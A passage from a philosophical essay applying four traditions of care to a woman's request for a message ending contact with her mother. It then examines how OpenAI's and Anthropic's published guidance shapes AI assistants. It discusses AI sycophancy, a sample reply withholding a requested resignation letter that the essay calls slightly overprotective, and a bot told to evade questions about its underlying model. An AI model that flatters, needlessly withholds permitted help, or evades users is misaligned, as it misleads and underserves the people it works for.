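In Ukpokolo's collection, Metz retells a story about two groups of nuns at one convent. After their chores and prayers, the German nuns often went on knitting or sewing, while the African nuns sat and talked. The Germans thought the Africans were not diligent enough, and the Africans thought the Germans cared more about practical matters than about people. The African nuns had a point, but a German nun who liked to knit in silence might have found their company oppressive. Critics call this pressure to join in the "dark side" of Ubuntu. It can also affect consensus, since the last dissenter at a long meeting may give in because everyone wants to go home.

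Metz answers that solidarity limits identity, so a community should give up a harmful custom such as clitoridectomy. He also holds that a custom has moral weight only if people have willingly adopted it. If many people have willingly followed it for a long time, and it is central to who they are, it may be worth protecting even though it does not improve their lives. But it is hard to know who is willing. If a woman would lose her friends and family by objecting, an outsider can learn very little from her silence. The power to question the community, which Gyekye attributes to individuals, is most useful to people who can exercise it without losing their friends and family.

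If a young man's parents and church throw him out because he is gay, then on a strict reading of Menkiti they may be able to withhold full personhood from him. The 2007 principle does not clearly protect him either. He can say "we" about his family, but Metz's second condition fails because they no longer include him, and his presence at dinner would produce discord. He could restore the peace by pretending to be straight, but his family would then be living with a false version of him. The judgements that Metz set out to explain even include a duty to marry someone of the other sex and have children.

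The later principle gives a better answer. The young man can still love and be loved, so his parents wrong him when they treat him as if he couldn't. He doesn't have to stay near them in case they change their minds, because he can share a life with friends. A confidant who wanted to preserve his relationships could help him build these friendships and leave his parents a way to apologise.

In *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, Molefe objects that a theory that bases special concern on relationships fails to value the individual for her own sake. The young man might well feel this if a relative helped him only to heal the family. Metz's later wording partly answers the objection by giving weight to each individual. But it values individuals for their capacity to relate to others, and someone who loves her brother may think he would matter just as much without that capacity.

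### Is Ubuntu a recent invention?

Christian Gade, in *The Historical Development of the Written Discourses on Ubuntu* (2011), traced the word in print back to 1846. The texts he found from before 1950 all define ubuntu as a human quality. Writers began to call it a philosophy or an ethic only later in the twentieth century. The earliest texts Gade found that explain ubuntu with the saying "a person is a person through other persons" date from 1993 to 1995, during South Africa's transition from apartheid.

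Bell and Metz partly explain the lack of early books on Ubuntu. Ubuntu belongs to an oral tradition that European colonists ignored or denigrated, and Africans have had substantial opportunities to write about it as academics only since the mid-twentieth century. Politicians and scholars of the 1990s could still have reshaped the idea because a divided country needed one that everybody could share.

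Other doubts concern how Metz builds his theory. Allais (2022), in *Humanness and Harmony*, accepts that ubuntu is an important value but questions in what sense Metz's theory, which derives all of right and wrong from it, is African. Futter, in *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, thinks ubuntu may be the name of a virtue, and that Metz's method would then distort it. He applies the method to *sophrosyne*, an ancient Greek ideal, to show how. Metz also chose to leave God and the ancestors out of the foundations of his theory, although many Africans have thought of community as including both. Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that Metz still relies on metaphysics when he derives people's moral status from their properties.

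Metz has a fair reply to some of this. He was looking for a principle that most Africans would have good reason to accept, given other things that many of them believe. He never claimed to report what most Africans believe. His theory is African roughly in the sense that it is a new theory built from beliefs common in Africa.

A recent origin would not make Ubuntu false as an ethic, and care ethics itself dates only from the 1980s. But the tradition's age does matter when someone cites it to end an argument. If an uncle in Harare tells his niece that their people have never cut off a mother, he is making a historical claim, and she is entitled to ask him how he knows.

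## One request, four answers

So far, the woman who wants to stop speaking to her mother has confided in someone with no particular relation to her. Suppose now that she confides in her older sister, who is also the mother's daughter. It is a Sunday afternoon two weeks after the quarrel, and the woman is calm. She asks her sister for a message that will end contact with their mother for good. She has not asked for one before. Their mother criticises her constantly but has never hit her. An aunt and a grandmother have already heard both sides and failed to make peace.

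*I talked to 68 adults who went no-contact with their families* (Reczek, 2026) cites survey data from the United States in which 6 per cent of adult children had a period of estrangement from their mothers and 26 per cent from their fathers. The people Reczek interviewed had usually become estranged gradually, after years of friction. A sister who asks only about the latest quarrel will therefore probably miss most of what led to the estrangement.

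### What each sister would do

Imagine four versions of this sister, each a moderate member of her tradition.

The care ethicist asks the woman what the last few years have been like and listens before forming a plan. She gently raises her doubts, asking whether the woman has thought about Christmas or about their mother falling ill. Noddings thought a carer should drop such questions once the other person has clearly faced them and they only cause pain. The sister then sits with the woman while she writes, and objects only to lines meant to wound. *Shunning the Infidel*, a paper on religious exclusion, attributes to care ethics a duty to sustain relationships, but treats cutting someone off as an important check on self-effacing care. The sister can therefore accept the break without being glad of it. She calls the next day because, as *Communication Surrounding Estrangement* reports, adult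 children often suffer great pain even when they are confident in the decision.

The liberal sister asks what the woman wants to say, checks that the woman has her facts right and that nobody is pushing her, and gives her own opinion once, frankly. That opinion may be severe. Philosophers disagree about what grown children owe their parents, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* sets out five theories, which appeal to debt, friendship, gratitude or the special goods that parents and children can give each other. Barbara Bleisch, who wrote *Why We Owe Our Parents Nothing*, still told the magazine Fritz+Fränzi that breaking off contact is always a breach of trust, though it may be a justified one. Even if the sister thinks this breach unjustified, she has no right to prevent it. Their mother will be hurt, but the harm principle doesn't apply, because nobody has a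 right to another adult's company. The sister writes the message as the woman wants it, or says openly that she would rather not.

The Confucian, who is the woman's sister, asks whether she has told their mother, privately and respectfully, what she has done wrong. The philosopher Tu Weiming told Volodzko in the interview *Tu Weiming* that a son's responsibility is to help his father become more fatherly. So the sister first drafts a letter of remonstrance, and she may offer to deliver it. If the woman still wants a final break, the sister declines to write that letter, since she thinks neither of them can stop being a daughter. She can still help the woman keep her distance, with fewer visits, a card at New Year and a promise to come if their mother is ill. The sister also starts visiting their mother more often.

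The Ubuntu sister asks what would have to happen before the two women could sit at one table again. Molly, one of Reczek's interviewees, told her mother that she needed her to acknowledge the horrible things she had done, and was still waiting a decade after the break. The Ubuntu sister would like this kind of message because it shows the mother how to come back. If the woman refuses to leave any way back, the sister tells her that she is giving up part of herself. But she doesn't trick her or wear her down, because a daughter who comes to lunch under pressure isn't sharing a life with her mother. Metz thinks family ties between adults are valuable partly because the adults stay together of their own accord.

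This sister therefore helps with the message, argues against the word "never", and tells both women that she will pass on a message if either changes her mind. Someone in that position can matter years later. *A qualitative exploration of reunification post alienation* studied parents who had lost contact with their alienated children. Two of the parents traced the renewed contact to someone who had asked their grown child curious questions. In one case, a friend had simply remarked to the son that he never talked about his mum.

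### Changing one fact at a time

**If the mother has been violent**, all four sisters now ask first whether the woman is safe. The liberal sister's draft hardly changes, because she would have written the message anyway. The care ethicist stops asking about Christmas. The Ubuntu sister no longer looks for an early way back, because solidarity limits what can be asked of the woman for the sake of belonging. Any return has to wait until the mother admits what she did and is no longer dangerous.

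The Confucian's answer changes the most, though how much depends on which Confucians she trusts. Sarkissian notes that Zhu Xi's primer for the young taught that no parents in the world are in the wrong. A sister raised on this teaching might still send the woman back. But a sister who shares Ivanhoe's view that parents must earn filial piety, or agrees with Tu that obeying an abusive father distorts Confucian principles, will help the woman pack.

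People outside philosophy disagree about this too. A survivor of her mother's abuse argues in the NZ Herald that estrangement is often the most moral option and that encouraging people to stay is immoral. Writers in Scientific American hold that open communication is the key to reconciliation, whatever the origins of the conflict. They may be right about how families reconcile, but a woman who is afraid of being hit can't communicate openly, so their advice is no reason to delay her leaving.

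**She writes at 2 a.m., an hour after the quarrel.** The four sisters nearly agree here. Each would ask her to wait until morning and might offer to save a draft. The liberal sister can rely on Mill's exception for agitated people, but she still shouldn't take the daughter's phone away. This case is less urgent than Mill's unsafe bridge, because the daughter can follow a furious message with another one in the morning.

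The sisters disagree again in the morning. If the woman still wants to send the message after sleeping, the liberal sister has no further reason to stall. The Confucian and Ubuntu sisters would use the delay to reach the mother.

**She has asked three times over a year.** Her wish may be settled or she may be torn, and a sister has to find out which. *Communication Surrounding Estrangement* describes a cycle in which an adult child tries to reconnect, finds that the parent's behaviour hasn't changed, and withdraws again. If the woman has been through this cycle twice, she knows more about her chances than anyone advising her. If she asked twice before and never sent anything, the care ethicist would want to know what stopped her.

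After the woman's third calm request, the liberal stops discussing it, since raising the same doubts again would be a way of controlling her. The Ubuntu sister now turns to the mother, who has had a year to respond. The Confucian answer changes least, because the old texts that tell a child to keep serving after her protests fail set no time limit.

**The helper is a stranger.** The liberal's answer barely changes, because the woman has the same authority over her life whomever she asks, though a stranger has more freedom to say no. The care ethicist thinks a stranger who is asked for help should respond, but the stranger has to ask many more questions, having never seen the mother and daughter together.

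The Confucian answer changes a good deal if the helper is a stranger. She isn't the mother's daughter, so she betrays no duty of her own by writing the letter, but she also has no standing to lecture someone else's family. The stranger would probably ask whether the woman has a sister or an old teacher to talk to, and if the woman insists, she might write something courteous and brief. A stranger guided by Ubuntu would welcome the woman warmly but be reluctant to help end a relationship whose other members she has never met.

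**Nobody has consulted the elders.** The liberal may suggest talking to the aunt but doesn't require it. The care ethicist has more reason to urge this because, as Metz observes, care ethicists and African ethicists both distrust solitary reflection and favour dialogue among the people affected. Those people include the grandmother, who may lose her Sunday lunches. The Confucian would ask the aunt to speak to the mother, who may accept from her sister what she would resent from her daughter.

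This fact matters most to the Ubuntu sister, who would want to wait to write until someone respected had heard both women. She should get the woman's agreement before telling anyone, since a shared life depends on openness. She should also consider who the elders are. Metz notes that the elders whose consensus traditionally settled disputes were typically men, and three uncles who owe the mother money would not give her daughter a fair hearing. The elders' advice need not be binding.

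The table arranges the moderate answers by the four questions that a conception of care must settle. It also lists the changed fact that matters most for each view.

| | Care ethics | Liberal respect | Confucian benevolence | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement fixes what is good for her? | Hers and the carer's, reached by close attention | Hers, once she is calm and informed | Hers in part, guided by what being a daughter involves | Hers, formed with the people who share her life |
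| What may the carer do against her wishes? | Raise doubts; refuse to help wound the mother | Warn her; ask for a short delay; openly decline | Decline a final break; keep serving the mother | Argue for a way back, without tricks or pressure |
| Where does the claim to help come from? | Her need and their relationship | Her request | The sister's role, which also binds her to the mother | The life the family shares |
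| What counts as success? | She is better off and feels cared for | She says what she meant to say and stands by it | The mother is corrected and the tie survives | Both women can return on honest terms |
| Which changed fact matters most? | The violence | The hour | The violence | The missing elders |

### Defaults and exceptions

In the variants, the four accounts don't divide neatly into liberals who defer, Confucians who intervene, and Ubuntu thinkers and care ethicists who protect relationships. At 2 a.m. the liberal asks the woman to wait, which is a mild intervention. The Confucian defers to the woman when they are strangers and protects the family when they are sisters. The Ubuntu sister cares most about the relationship, yet she lets the woman end it. Concern for relationships also isn't unique to non-Western or feminist thought. Calcott and Earp, in *Relational moral philosophy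 needs relational moral psychology*, report Metz's own view that the dominant Western theories also give relationships real weight.

The views differ in their defaults and in the exceptions they allow. A liberal defers to the woman unless she is misinformed, coerced or in no state to decide. A Confucian tries to preserve the relationship unless that would be dangerous or wrong. An Ubuntu thinker also tries to preserve it, unless the ill-will is too great or the woman can't stay freely. Care ethicists are harder to place because they distrust general rules, but their default is probably to stay close to the woman and decide the rest from what they learn.

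The default matters most when the facts are unclear. Suppose the woman mentions that their mother once "went for" her and won't say more. The liberal can write the message without knowing what happened. The Confucian's answer depends on what happened, so she has to find out, and she may have to press a frightened person for details. But if nothing much happened, the liberal has helped end a relationship over a remark she didn't look into.

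### Are the views rivals?

The four sisters often seem to be doing different parts of one job. The care ethicist notices how the woman is feeling, the liberal remembers whose decision it is, and the Confucian and the Ubuntu sister consider the mother. Each part helps prevent a mistake. An inattentive liberal could type out a farewell for a woman who was hoping to be talked out of it, and an attentive sister who cared nothing for autonomy could treat the whole request as a symptom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilligan came to argue that care and justice are in harmony.

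A sensible sister might therefore combine the views. She would listen first, check the facts, and remind the woman of everyone the break will hurt. She would then offer a draft that leaves room for reconciliation, and do what the woman decides.

But a Confucian could fairly complain that this is still liberalism, because her tradition has supplied some useful advice while the liberal view still prevails. Oyowe makes a similar complaint about Metz, whose attempt to secure human rights within a communal ethic he compares to eating one's cake and having it. The sister has the same difficulty, because the decision to leave can't be the woman's alone if her family has any say in it beyond a right to be heard.

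Sander-Staudt (2006) recommends that care ethics and virtue ethics collaborate critically rather than merge in a way that lets one absorb the other. For the four views, this would mean continuing to use each to correct the others while accepting that they disagree. This is a good way to think about the problem, but the sister must eventually write the message or refuse.

The rivalry should also be taken seriously because Reczek's interviews suggest that the mother and daughter may be quarrelling about it. Some people believe in what Reczek calls "compulsory kinship". For example, a man takes in his sick father because he is his father, even if his father has said hurtful things to him. The estranged people Reczek interviewed believed in "democratized kinship", in which family ties last only while they bring mutual respect and support. Reczek thinks estrangement often happens when these beliefs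 conflict. If so, a sister who chooses one conception of care also takes a side in the quarrel.

Combining the views is hardest when the only thing wrong with a decision is its effect on someone else. Suppose the woman is calm and well informed and has now asked three times. Their mother is seventy-four, widowed and lonely, and has never done anything worse than criticise. The woman wants the message to say "never". The sister has listened, argued and suggested gentler wording, but the woman hasn't changed her mind. The sister must now decide whether the mother has a claim that the woman can't cancel, and whether the message will have succeeded if the woman is relieved but her mother stops eating. She can't settle this just by weighing the woman's freedom against the mother's loneliness, because the four views disagree about how much weight each deserves.

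The best answer is probably to let the woman decide what she sends and the sister decide what she writes. The sister can refuse to type "never", provided she admits why and doesn't stop the woman from typing it. This answer favours the liberal account, but the other traditions have their own reasons not to force the woman to stay, such as Metz's insistence on freely kept ties and Mencius's fear of estrangement. A strict Confucian will still think the sister has failed their mother, though the sister remains free to do something about that, such as driving to their mother's house the same evening.

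### Hearing one side

An AI assistant that receives the same request is in a much weaker position than the sister, who has known their mother all her life, can phone her, and will see both women afterwards. The assistant may have only what the woman types. She may not mention that her mother hit her, that she has asked twice before, or that she hasn't told her aunt, though each of these facts would change at least one of the four answers.

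It also hears only her side. Research summarised in *From family estrangement to empowered exits* found that parents tend to blame estrangement on outside pressures such as a divorce, while their children tend to blame the parents' failings, such as a lack of respect for the children's values or boundaries. The mother and daughter could both describe the estrangement honestly and still ask for very different messages.

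Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, found young adults who worried about this. They asked 17 people in the United States, aged 20 to 25, to imagine how a chatbot should help with emotional difficulties, including conflicts. One didn't want it to make the other person "feel like a villain". Another said that when ChatGPT agreed with him, he felt surer of himself and told the other person that they could ask it too. Liu and Ishfaq suggest that a chatbot should help users find their own words and ask how the other person has behaved in the past. The study is too small to show that this would work, but it seems sensible, since the woman's answers might reveal the violence or the two earlier requests. The chatbot would still have only her answers, though, and the mother might have answered differently.

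## What AI developers ask of a helpful assistant

A chatbot that receives the woman's request has to respond after hearing only her side, and how it responds depends partly on its developer. Some developers publish a model specification, a statement of how they intend their AI models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT and includes many short sample exchanges, with good and bad replies marked. These examples show whose judgement counts and what a helper may do against someone's wishes, though OpenAI did not write the document as a theory of care.

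OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it usually writes the specification for up to three months ahead, and that its models do not yet fully behave as intended.

### A chain of command

OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from. "Root" rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by the company's adjustable rules, the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and the instructions of users. Guidelines come last, and even an implied request can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. OpenAI makes as many rules as it can into guidelines, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

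Because developers outrank users, the assistant sometimes defers to someone other than the person it is helping. If a company tells its maths tutor to give hints, a pupil who demands the full solution should still get hints, which is probably good for the pupil. But the assistant should also comply if a shop tells it to steer customers towards the shop's own products.

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI calls this the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue it on their own. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. It bases this on the liberal values of autonomy and intellectual freedom. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on everyone's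 behalf.

This is a good argument against an assistant that lectures people whenever its developer disapproves of them. But OpenAI is still making moral choices, because somebody had to choose the rules that no user may override. OpenAI accepts that deciding what is helpful and safe involves value judgements, and argues that publishing the rules lets other people dispute them.

The clearest example of deferential care is a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply provides the plan and mentions heavy regulation, while a bad one begins with ethical questions. This judgment leaves out the people who might get lung cancer from the cigarettes, though a liberal could answer that most smokers are adults who make their own choices.

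OpenAI asks for more deference than the liberal philosophers did. Its assistant should refuse a request only when the chain of command requires it. Kant let a helper refuse to give people things she thought would not make them happy, and the woman's sister could leave the word "never" for her to type. An assistant without that freedom can't show approval or affection by helping. OpenAI's comparison of AI to basic internet infrastructure fits this rule, since people expect a telephone company to connect calls whether or not it approves of them.

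The assistant must also not do too much. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, it may suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative. When it books travel or edits files, it must stay within the limits the user has agreed to, even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's best interest. So it could not do what the brother did when he rang his sister's doctor during her manic episode. OpenAI itself, however, monitors conversations automatically for breaches of its policies and, after a person has reviewed a case, may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

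### Honesty and second thoughts

Someone who defers to other people's decisions can still tell them things they don't want to hear. OpenAI wants its assistant to be polite, but not to tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive it. The bad reply is that she surely will if the user is truly sorry. People who ask for a critique of their work should get what the company calls "a firm sounding board". Such an assistant would tell the retired accountant that his memoir was dull before he spent his savings on it.

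Such honesty is part of deferential care, because the accountant can't decide for himself whether to publish if someone has misled him about the book. But OpenAI lets users and developers override honesty with explicit instructions. A user who asks for invented statistics for a satirical article has agreed to them. In another example, a company has told its bot, Fred, not to reveal which model it runs on. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. The user hasn't agreed to this evasion, which serves only the company.

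In a harder example, a user furious about missed promotions asks for a resignation letter so they can quit the next day. The user has previously told the assistant that saving for a home and keeping a stable income are top priorities. In the reply OpenAI approves, the assistant doesn't write the letter yet. It mentions the home, points out that quitting without another income could delay the down payment, and suggests other steps. OpenAI considers simply writing the letter a mistake.

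This intervention is mild and concerns only means, since the home is the user's own aim. The assistant also explains itself, as Shiffrin thought Alice should have done when she refused to build Bob's shelves. It should raise a concern briefly, without pressing it, and respect the user's decision once the user has understood. Confucius gave much the same advice about counselling friends. Even so, the example seems slightly too protective. The home may matter less to the user after another year without promotion, and drafting the letter doesn't commit the user to sending it. The assistant could write the letter and mention the home in the same reply.

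OpenAI also tells its assistant to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and human flourishing. This looks like a short objective list of what is good for people, presented as a guess about what they want. The guess is probably right about most users, but it allows the assistant to question a request by appealing to wishes the user has never expressed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that the company's models should help users "make their own best decisions", but this doesn't address cases where the decision that is most a person's own is not the best one.

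### When the assistant steps in

Under some rules, the assistant should show care by intervening. If a user on a video call is working under scaffolding that looks about to fall, OpenAI wants the assistant to speak up unasked. If a user walks away from a pan on a lit stove, the assistant should say nothing until it sees dark smoke, because OpenAI counts a premature warning as a fault.

The assistant should intervene more firmly when someone seems unwell. If a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope, the assistant should express concern and suggest a crisis line instead of giving directions to a shop. Another user hasn't slept for two nights, feels incredible and close to universal truths, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The assistant should leave out the flights, suggest rest and encourage the user to talk to a professional or a trusted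 relative.

Mill's exception for delirious or agitated people would probably cover this, and the user can still look up flights elsewhere. It is harder to know who is ill, since a student who has stayed up for two nights to finish a thesis might also feel wonderful and want to see the Northern Lights. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If experts disagree that often about what a good reply is, the assistant will sometimes frustrate a healthy person's plan. Users cannot switch the rule off, because OpenAI made it a root rule.

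### The other people in a user's life

Another root rule requires the assistant to support users' connections with other people. The assistant may not have any kind of relationship with a user that weakens the user's ability or desire to form those connections. OpenAI added the rule in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. That month, the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a sample reply to someone who prefers talking to AI, the assistant explains that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them.

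This rule protects relationships, but less than a Confucian or an Ubuntu thinker would want. It mainly stops the assistant from competing with a user's friends and family, and it gives those people no claims of their own. In one OpenAI example, a user feels misunderstood and is thinking of dropping all their friends. OpenAI wants the assistant to reply that this might leave the user even more alone, and to suggest that the user share their feelings with the friends. The reply doesn't mention that the friends might be hurt.

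The woman who wants to break with her mother falls between three of OpenAI's examples. If her request is like the one about friends, the assistant should gently question it. If it is more like a user's question about whether to leave a boyfriend, the assistant should tell her that only she can decide, and perhaps ask when her feelings began to change. But that user wanted advice, whereas the woman has already decided and wants a message.

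The resignation letter is probably the closest example to the woman's request, and there the right reply depends on what the user has said before. If the woman once told the assistant that she hoped her children would know their grandmother, it should remind her of this before writing the message. Otherwise it should write the message. The assistant may consider third parties when it interprets an unclear instruction, but hers is clear, so it should consider her mother's loneliness only if she does.

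### A different standard for teenagers

Kant and Mill both made exceptions for children, and OpenAI has done so for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It also commits the company to encouraging offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and being open about what they can expect. The default for teenagers is therefore much closer to intervening care, and also includes relationship-preserving care.

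According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT can redirect a teenager who seems to be looking for a homework shortcut to a mode that works through the problem step by step. Parents can set quiet hours and receive notifications in a few high-risk situations. The assistant should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

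Most adults would want this for a thirteen-year-old. It is less clearly right for a seventeen-year-old girl who has solved twenty similar equations and wants to check the last one. She may be grateful later, but people who intervene usually expect gratitude, so that expectation is a weak reason to intervene. The advice to involve trusted adults also needs judgement. If a gay teenager is afraid that his parents will throw him out, telling them could put him in danger. OpenAI sensibly lists other trusted adults and professionals alongside parents, so the assistant has someone else to suggest.

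OpenAI estimates users' ages, and said that when it isn't confident, it would apply the teenage version and let adults verify their age. So a woman of forty could receive a teenager's protections until she proves her age. This is a nuisance for her, but treating a vulnerable child as an adult could be much worse, so the default is defensible.

### What Anthropic wants from Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* reported in January 2026 that the company had released an updated "constitution" for Claude, whose earlier version had concentrated on explicit principles. Anthropic now trains Claude to be broadly good and to reason about what that means in different circumstances. Amanda Askell, who is in charge of shaping Claude's character, told Axios that the document should help Claude behave in a way that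 suits its situation.

Noddings distrusted rules for the same reason. Rachels complained that an ethics like hers is too vague to guide anyone, and OpenAI makes a similar argument about AI models. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, it argues, people could not debate where the limits should lie, and the model would make all those decisions. This argument applies only partly to Anthropic's constitution, which is public and contains much more than a single rule. OpenAI also expects that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters in a model's behaviour. The two companies therefore differ more in emphasis than in principle, as Noddings and Held did.

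Askell also told Axios that people across cultures share some ethics. She said nobody likes being manipulated, everybody likes being respected, and "we like people looking out for us without being paternalistic". This seems true of people receiving care. Even the South African woman whose sister padlocked the gate took the keys and went for her walk. But carers disagree about what to do when they can't look out for someone without being paternalistic. All four versions of the woman's sister could accept Askell's description and still give different answers about the message.

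Askell is more specific about sycophancy, writing that it is all right to say things that are hard to hear, if one isn't harsh, and that doing so is "a way of exemplifying care for the person". OpenAI defends honesty mainly as a condition of trust, whereas Askell presents it as something a caring person does. Askell's view is closer to Confucian remonstrance, which is partly for the other person's sake. The difference might show when someone doesn't ask for an opinion. An assistant that was honest only to keep people's trust could format the accountant's memoir without commenting on its quality, but one that behaved as a caring friend would probably mention the problem before he paid the printer.

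### Proposals from researchers

Developers' rules mostly concern single replies. *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), by Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, considers the whole relationship between a user and an assistant. It starts from values that make human relationships appropriate, including benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, and identifies ways assistants might violate them. An assistant could harm users directly, limit their personal development or exploit their emotional dependence. Users could also come to rely on it for practical things even though nobody is adequately committed to their needs.

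This last risk is easy to miss if we look only at an assistant's replies. Suppose the widower has planned his meals and appointments with the same assistant for three years, and the company withdraws it. He would be stuck even if every reply had been good. In early 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users fifteen days' notice before it retired GPT-4o, a model some of them had used for much longer than the notice period. A human carer would need a good reason to leave on such short notice.

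Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2024), start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. They argue that an AI system gives people meaningful assistance when it makes them better able to advance their life plans and well-being, and upholds their basic rights. They contrast this with unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. Their view resembles deferential care because the life plans belong to the user, but it also requires that the assistance leave the user better able to advance them. A boy who gets every algebra answer he asks for may be no better able to become the engineer he hopes to be.

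A third proposal, Civic AI, builds on Tronto's account of care. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, developed it with Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They turn Tronto's five qualities of good care into requirements for AI systems and add a sixth, symbiosis, by which they mean roughly that systems should stay local and limited. *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, July 2026) describes the aim of Civic AI as AI that is attentive, responsive and accountable to the people it serves, rather than optimised mainly for engagement, efficiency or profit.

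Imagine a care home that installs an AI system to listen for falls at night. Someone who followed OpenAI's approach would write rules for what the system should do when it hears a noise. Someone who followed Tronto would also ask who decided that the residents needed it, who must answer for a fall it misses, and whether a resident who hates it can have it removed from her room. These are better questions for a care home, but they are harder to apply to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, who have no common institution through which to hold it to account.

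### Can an assistant be a carer?

An assistant could follow all these rules and still not care about anyone. For Noddings, caring requires engrossment, which means taking in what the other person feels, and motivational displacement, which means turning one's motivation towards their projects. OpenAI asks for something that looks like displacement, since its assistant may pursue no goals except those that follow from its instructions. But Noddings's carer sets aside projects of her own to make room for someone else's, and an assistant built without any has nothing to set aside. Nobody knows whether an assistant is capable of engrossment. OpenAI treats AI consciousness as an open question and says its assistant should neither affirm nor deny it.

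OpenAI lets the assistant tell adults that it cares about human well-being and "loves humanity", provided that it doesn't pretend to have feelings. This is hard to reconcile, because most people think of love as a feeling. The rule for teenagers is clearer. If an assistant that implies it has feelings could mislead a sixteen-year-old, it could also mislead some eighteen-year-olds.

Users may still feel cared for. For Noddings this isn't enough, because they can recognise care only if it exists. If the assistant does not care, a user who feels cared for is mistaken, much as the accountant was about the friend who flattered him. Kittay's completion of care doesn't solve the problem either, because a user who takes up an assistant's help as care can complete that care only if it already exists.

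A Confucian would ask what role the assistant has. OpenAI describes it both as a tool and as something like a conscientious employee. A tool doesn't protest when its owner is going wrong. The employee is more like one of Mencius's ministers, who could protest and resign, though an assistant can only protest. OpenAI also wants it to sound by default like a colleague and not a close friend, which gives it a rough form of proper conduct. Confucians could accept this new role, as they presumably accepted doctors and schoolteachers. But Confucian roles carry obligations on both sides, and people have barely begun to discuss what a user would owe an assistant.

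Ubuntu is the hardest account for an assistant to satisfy, because it requires a shared life. A user and an assistant can coordinate on a tax return, but it is doubtful that the assistant thinks of itself as part of a "we", and OpenAI's rule about real-world ties discourages it from becoming central to the user's sense of "we". Metz's two strangers, who press buttons to send each other meals, at least wish each other well, whereas the assistant may provide help without goodwill, as the buttons do.

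Tronto's account is the easiest to satisfy, because she thinks of care as work. An assistant can notice that a user has stopped mentioning food, give competent advice, and change the advice when it doesn't help. But it can't take responsibility in her sense, because nobody can hold it to account if things go wrong. That responsibility has to fall to the company that runs it or to whoever arranged for it to help. Perhaps, then, people care for others through an assistant, as the widower's sons care for him by sending money. On this view, a company that provides the assistant but never has to answer for how well it works would be a clear case of what Tronto calls privileged irresponsibility.

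### The care-washing charge

Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues think that AI companies are borrowing the moral authority of carers. They cite Anthropic's constitution, in which, they say, Anthropic asks Claude for genuine care and attention to users' well-being, autonomy and dignity. They use the term "care-washing" for using such language to disguise conduct that serves the company. For example, flattery keeps people using a product, and assistants in clinics and care homes can collect valuable data about people at their most vulnerable. They argue that the caring thing would often be to discourage people from using the product at all.

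These incentives are real, but the article offers little evidence that either OpenAI or Anthropic is disguising anything. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising its models' replies for users' benefit, rather than for revenue or for time users spend without benefit. A company that was care-washing would make the same promise, so this doesn't refute the charge, but it does give outsiders something to check. The language can't be the main problem either, because Civic AI uses the same words. The three authors chiefly want accountability, through minimum standards and independent oversight, which is a reasonable demand whatever words a company uses.

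They also state that AI systems do not feel, relate or care in the human sense, though they admit that some people dispute this. Arguably, we can judge what an assistant does without settling that question. A nurse who turns an unconscious patient every two hours prevents bedsores, whether or not she is thinking about the patient. Engster's standard for good care can be applied in the same way, by asking whether someone who cared for and respected the user would have given a particular reply. The flattering reply to the accountant fails this test, even if the assistant turns out to be conscious and fond of him.

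This reply is convincing about single answers. But motive still matters in people, partly because it helps us predict what they will do when nobody is watching. The daughter who loves her father looks in the fridge without being told to. If we can't rely on an assistant's motives, we have to test its conduct in many more situations than we would test a daughter's, including ones its developer did not foresee.

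Judging an assistant's conduct also leaves the paper's other two concerns largely unaddressed, because both outcomes could arise even if every reply were good. The first is that once people accept that technology can "care", they will expect less of care and find the absence of other people easier to accept. The second is that governments will treat AI as a remedy for carers' needs and give carers, most of whom are women, even less support.

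Suppose the widower has an assistant that reminds him to eat, talks to him over lunch, notices when he sounds unwell and regularly suggests that he ring his daughter. The assistant passes every test of its conduct, but his elder son hears how well it is doing and stops phoning on Sundays. We would have to judge the son's conduct as well as the assistant's to see what has gone wrong.

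## How AI assistants behave when tested

Researchers have studied many AI assistants by analysing millions of conversations, asking chatbots about other people's quarrels, and asking people to live without AI for two weeks. Their findings depend partly on what they counted as a good reply. If a woman asks for a message ending contact with her mother, one test may reward an assistant for arguing with her and another for writing it.

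### Training on approval

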